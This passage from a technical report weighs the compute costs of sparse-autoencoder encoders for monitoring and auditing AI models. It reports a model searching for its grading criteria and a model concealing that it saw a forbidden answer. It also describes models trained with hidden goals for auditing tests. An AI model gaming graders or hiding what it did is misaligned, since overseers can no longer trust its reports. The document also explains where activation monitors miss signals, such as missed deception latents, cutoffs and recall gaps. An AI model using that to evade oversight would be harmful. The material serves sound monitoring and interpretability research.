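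Another option is to reduce the computation in each full scan. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained coders whose encoder rows and decoder vectors have only a few nonzero entries. On Qwen2.5-3B, using vectors with seven nonzero entries cut both the number of learned decoder values and the number of multiplications needed to score the dictionary by a factor of 293. The coder scored 84% as high as an ordinary coder on a measure of how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions.

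Testing an approximate version of matching pursuit takes extra care because selecting a different latent at one step changes every later residual. Two runs may select quite different latents and still reconstruct the activation equally well. An engineer can measure the search itself by giving the exact and approximate searches the same residual at each step and comparing the latents they select.

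## Choosing an encoder for a given safety task

Safety teams use sparse coders to watch for known warning signs, look for unexpected behaviour in large collections of transcripts, and examine a few transcripts closely. These tasks differ in how many tokens they involve, how many latents they need and how much harm a missed latent does, so no single encoder suits them all.

### What safety teams do with sparse coders

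In April 2026, Anthropic described how it had used latents to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. The description is in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The monitoring worked as follows:

1. The team listed concepts to watch for, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested.
2. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts and used them to find matching latents.
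3. The team periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript.
4. It flagged a transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those with a dull explanation, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning clusters.

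In one of the flagged transcripts, the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work while a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active. Anthropic had not monitored training at this scale before. Its description omits the dictionary size and the number of tokens.

Other teams report smaller encoding jobs, such as the one in *AuditBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that look for hidden behaviours in language models. One of the agents' tools runs the model on 50 prompts, encodes its activations with Goodfire's coder for Llama 3.3 70B and keeps the 50 strongest latents on each token. A language model then discards latents that track only syntax. It also discards positions where the active latents don't form a coherent group.

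Jiang and colleagues used the same coder, which has 65,536 latents, to compare how language models behave. They gave each model about a thousand prompts and looked for latents that were active in a larger share of one model's answers than of the others'. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. For such comparisons, their method used 3.5 million language model tokens, while two methods in which a language model read the answers directly used 25 million and 28 million.

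Exact encoding with 65,536 latents adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter model, so neither project needed approximate search. Approximate search becomes useful only if teams apply much wider dictionaries to much more text.

They may not do so, because sparse coders have new competitors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which uses one copy of the language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. An AI investigator used this tool to review flagged transcripts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The tool is far too slow for a full scan. Writing a 100-token description for a model like Kimi K2 takes about 27 times as much arithmetic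 as scoring 16.8 million latents. Descriptions can also include invented details.

Demand for ways to read activations is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully decomposing models towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

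### When a probe is enough

A linear probe is a learned direction used to detect one property. The simplest way to make one is to average the activations on texts that have the property, average those on similar texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. Running the probe takes one inner product per token, or about 14,000 operations at Kimi K2's width of 7,168.

Running a probe takes as many operations as scoring a single latent, but a probe needs less compute overall because it doesn't require a dictionary. At Goodfire's speed, collecting activations for 1,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens each takes about five minutes of GPU time. Goodfire used 480 GPU-hours to collect the activations for its sparse autoencoder.

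A probe can detect only what its maker thought to look for, and even then it can be unreliable. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness by comparing prompts that mentioned a test with prompts that described the same situation without mentioning one. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with verbal descriptions of the activations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the model's own neurons as detectors of harmful text, which requires neither a dictionary nor labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

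A team that can write good examples of a behaviour should therefore try a probe first. The contrasting texts Anthropic used to identify latents could also have trained probes. Latents have two advantages. A reviewer can see what else activates a latent in ordinary text, and a dictionary contains latents for concepts nobody thought to list. For example, Anthropic added some latents to its watch list after noticing them in individual transcripts.

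### Watching known latents

A monitor for a fixed list of latents can score those rows exactly and ignore the rest of the dictionary. An approximate index would save very little and could miss the latents that matter most. For 10,000 latents at a width of 7,168, exact scoring takes 143 million operations per token, about 0.2% of Kimi K2's forward pass. A billion tokens take about three minutes on one H200. The rows occupy 143 MB, compared with 240 GB for all 16.8 million, so even a monitor on a single conversation adds less than 1% to the model's memory traffic.

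#### Replacing TopK with a stored cutoff

Scoring only the listed rows is enough for a JumpReLU coder, but under TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on scores the monitor hasn't computed. In the earlier example with six latents, no single cutoff works for both tokens, because latent 2 was inactive on the first token with a score of 1.6, while latent 4 was active on the second with a score of 0.3.

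The usual fix is to store a fixed cutoff. The engineer encodes a sample of tokens exactly, records the kth-highest score on each one, and uses the average as the cutoff for all later tokens. This takes about five minutes for a million tokens. The stored cutoff and TopK treat a latent differently only when its score falls between the stored cutoff and the token's own kth-highest score.

For most alarms, this disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose no token in the sample has a 64th-highest score above 3, and a deception latent raises an alarm at 8. When the latent reaches 8, it is well above the token's 64th-highest score, so TopK would have kept it too. The monitor therefore raises the same alarms as it would with full encoding, provided new text resembles the sample. The engineer should repeat the check on unusual text, since a token that strongly activates many latents can have a much higher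 64th-highest score.

Some tasks also require detecting weak activations. For these, the engineer can store two cutoffs, the lowest and highest values of the kth score in the sample. The encoder treats a watched latent as inactive if it scores below the lower cutoff and as active if it scores above the higher one. It scores the whole dictionary only for tokens where a watched latent falls between the two. If that happens on 5% of tokens, a billion tokens take about four GPU-hours.

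#### Too many alarms

Reviewing flagged transcripts takes far more effort than computing the scores. If each latent flags 1% of transcripts independently, a list of 50 latents flags 39% of them. With 10,000 latents, the average transcript gets 100 flags. To keep the share of transcripts flagged near 1%, each of those latents could flag only about one transcript in a million, and setting thresholds that precisely would require a calibration set of several million transcripts. A short list of well-tested latents is more useful than a long one, even though scoring the longer list takes almost no compute.

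### Searching transcripts for unexpected latents

Approximate search is most useful when nobody knows which latents will matter, because the encoder then has to search the whole dictionary. Errors are also easier to tolerate in this case, since a behaviour that matters will usually appear in many transcripts and a person will check the results before acting on them.

Suppose a team wants to search a billion tokens of Kimi K2 transcripts using a dictionary with 16.8 million latents and k = 64. It can use a clustering index to find candidates and then encode 1% of the tokens exactly. Half of that 1% would be tokens that the first stage flagged, and the rest would be chosen at random.

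Exact checks take little time, so the first stage can open more clusters than in the earlier example. If it opens 512 of the 16,384 clusters instead of 128, it computes about 540,000 scores per token, 31 times fewer than exact encoding. In the idealized case where rows have a cosine of 0.5 with their cluster's centre, this raises recall from 91% to about 98%. The table gives GPU-hours on H200s, with the model running at Goodfire's speed.

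| | Exact encoding | 8-bit scan | Clustering index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model and saving activations | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Encoding every token | 84 | 42 | 2.7 |
| Encoding 1% exactly | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 244 | 203 | 164 |

For a single search, the index reduces the total by about a third, and the 8-bit scan reduces it by 17%. The 8-bit scan scores every latent, so it is the safer choice until someone has tested an index on a real dictionary. If the activations are already saved, the index takes 3.5 GPU-hours instead of 84, which makes it practical to repeat the search with other dictionaries.

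#### Choosing and checking the flagged tokens

Every token has 64 active latents, so the team cannot flag a token merely because a latent was active on it. As Jiang and colleagues did, it could compare how often each latent appears in two collections, such as transcripts from the new model and from its predecessor. The team could then run exact checks on 25,000 tokens for each of the 200 latents with the largest differences, which would use up the 5 million flagged tokens.

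These checks are essential for rare latents under TopK, because false activations can outnumber true ones. At 98% recall, a latent that is truly active on 10 of the billion tokens would also have about 76 false activations if false activations were spread evenly, so an unusual pattern in its recorded activations could come entirely from false ones.

Comparing two collections cancels some errors but not all. If the index finds 98% of a latent's activations in both, the difference between the models barely changes. If the index works worse on one kind of text, such as code, a model that writes more code may seem to activate the latents that the index often misses there less than it really does. The team can detect this by calculating recall on the random tokens separately for each collection and kind of text.

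#### What random checks can find

The flagged tokens cannot reveal a latent that the index never returns. The random ones can, if the latent is common enough. When the team encodes a random 0.5% of tokens exactly, the chance of seeing a latent that is active on m tokens is

1 − 0.995^m

The chance that random checks reveal a latent is 5% if it is active on 10 of the billion tokens, 39% if it is active on 100, and 95% if it is active on 600. Random checks therefore reliably reveal only latents with a density above about 6 in 10 million. For rarer latents that matter, the team has to test the index with stored or constructed examples.

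Sampling random tokens is better than sampling random transcripts. Suppose a latent's 600 activations all come from 60 transcripts. Encoding a random 0.5% of the transcripts in full gives only a 26% chance of including any of the 60, while encoding the same number of tokens, chosen at random from all the transcripts, gives a 95% chance of including at least one activation.

When random checks reveal a latent that the index always misses, the team can, without rebuilding the index, add the latent's row to a short list that the encoder scores on every token, regardless of which clusters it opens. A list of 10,000 rows adds about 2% to the arithmetic of the search.

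### Costs that faster search does not reduce

#### Saving activations

In the example, running the model takes 160 of the 164 GPU-hours, and the activations for a billion tokens occupy about 11 TB after compression. A team that cannot keep them all should choose the 5 million random tokens before the run and save only their activations, which take up about 55 GB. If it chose the tokens afterwards, it would have to rerun the model on nearly every transcript, because they are scattered so widely. Flagged tokens require less rerunning if they come from a small share of the transcripts.

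Each saved activation also needs a reliable record of its source. Inference programs such as SGLang combine tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and split long texts into pieces, so Goodfire had to save a text identifier and a position with each activation to reassemble the sequences. Without those records, the team couldn't trace a suspicious latent to the transcript that activated it.

#### Labelling latents

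A reviewer can do little with a latent without knowing what it responds to. Jiang and colleagues label a latent by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, then asking what the first ten have in common. If this takes 1,000 tokens per latent, labelling all 16.8 million would take 17 billion tokens, 17 times as many as the collection being searched. At Goodfire's speed for Kimi K2, reading those tokens would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, compared with 84 for exact encoding. A smaller model would need fewer GPU-hours, but labelling would still use most of the compute.

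The team should therefore label latents only after the search selects them. Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for the top 200 latents in their comparisons because the existing ones were sometimes poor. At the same assumed length, 200 labels take only 200,000 tokens. The team should take the phrases from tokens it has encoded exactly, because false activations could produce a misleading label.

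#### Retraining the dictionary

A new dictionary needs a new index, but a clustering index takes only about two minutes to build, plus about 50 minutes of exact encoding if it has to be fitted to 10 million sample tokens.

Training the dictionary takes thousands of times longer. On the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest coder, running Kimi K2 would take about 6,300 GPU-hours, and the encoder's forward pass would take another 3,300. The team would also have to choose a new watch list, set new cutoffs and alarm levels, write new labels and test recall again.

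Teams can avoid some of this by using one dictionary for several versions of a model. Anthropic trained its coder on one snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview and ran its analyses on various early versions. An index built from the encoder rows remains valid, but recall may change because the activations do. Anthropic also found that a latent's effect on the model's behaviour often changed during post-training, so an old label may no longer be a good guide to what the latent does.

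*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reuses a dictionary for a different model. It uses a few hundred transcripts to fit a linear map between the shared latents and the new model's activations, then looks for unusual behaviour in the part of the activations that the map cannot explain. In one test, the researchers trained models to have hidden goals, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. A small sparse autoencoder trained on the unexplained part learned latents whose most strongly activating examples named the brand. Across the hidden goals, such latents were on average 5 to 22 times as active on relevant text as on control text.

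### Auditing a few transcripts closely

An audit before a model's release often involves reading a small number of transcripts closely. If the 50 prompts in *AuditBench* had 1,000 tokens each, encoding them exactly with 16.8 million latents would take 15 seconds of GPU time. Encoding 10 million tokens would take 50 minutes. Building and testing an index would take longer than exact encoding, so an approximate encoder has no advantage for an audit of this size.

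Misses also do more harm, because auditors draw conclusions from inactive latents. Anthropic investigated a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, then ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggested an accident. Latents for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, and the model then concealed that it had seen the answer. If the model had made the search too broad on purpose, and an approximate encoder had missed an active deception latent as it did so, the auditors would have had the same evidence of an accident.

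Approximate search can also mislead circuit analysis, which traces how latents at one point in a model influence later latents and the output. If the search misses a latent, the circuit loses that latent and its connections, and under TopK an unrelated latent takes its place. A researcher could then attribute an effect to the wrong latents.

Experiments that test such explanations usually don't require a search. A researcher steers the model by adding a chosen latent's decoder vector to the activations, then observes how the behaviour changes. In Anthropic's tests, strengthening a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to look for credentials, because it more often refused to continue. An auditor would have expected the opposite from the label alone, so these experiments are needed even when the encoding is exact.

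Audits also identify latents for routine monitoring. Once exact encoding shows that a latent is active during an unwanted behaviour, a team can add its row to the watch list and score it on every later transcript.

The table summarises the choice of encoder for 16.8 million latents at Kimi K2's width. The budgets cover encoding only, on H200s.

| Task | Encoding budget | Misses the task can tolerate | Suitable methods |
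|---|---|---|---|
| Watching up to 10,000 known latents | 3 GPU-minutes per billion tokens | Weak activations below the alarm level | Exact scores for the listed rows, with a stored cutoff for TopK coders; probes where labelled examples exist |
| Searching a billion tokens for unexpected latents | 3.5 GPU-hours with an index, 43 with an 8-bit scan | Occasional misses of latents that appear in many transcripts | Clustering index or 8-bit scan, with exact encoding of flagged and random tokens |
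| Auditing up to 10 million tokens | Up to 50 GPU-minutes | None | Exact encoding of the whole dictionary |
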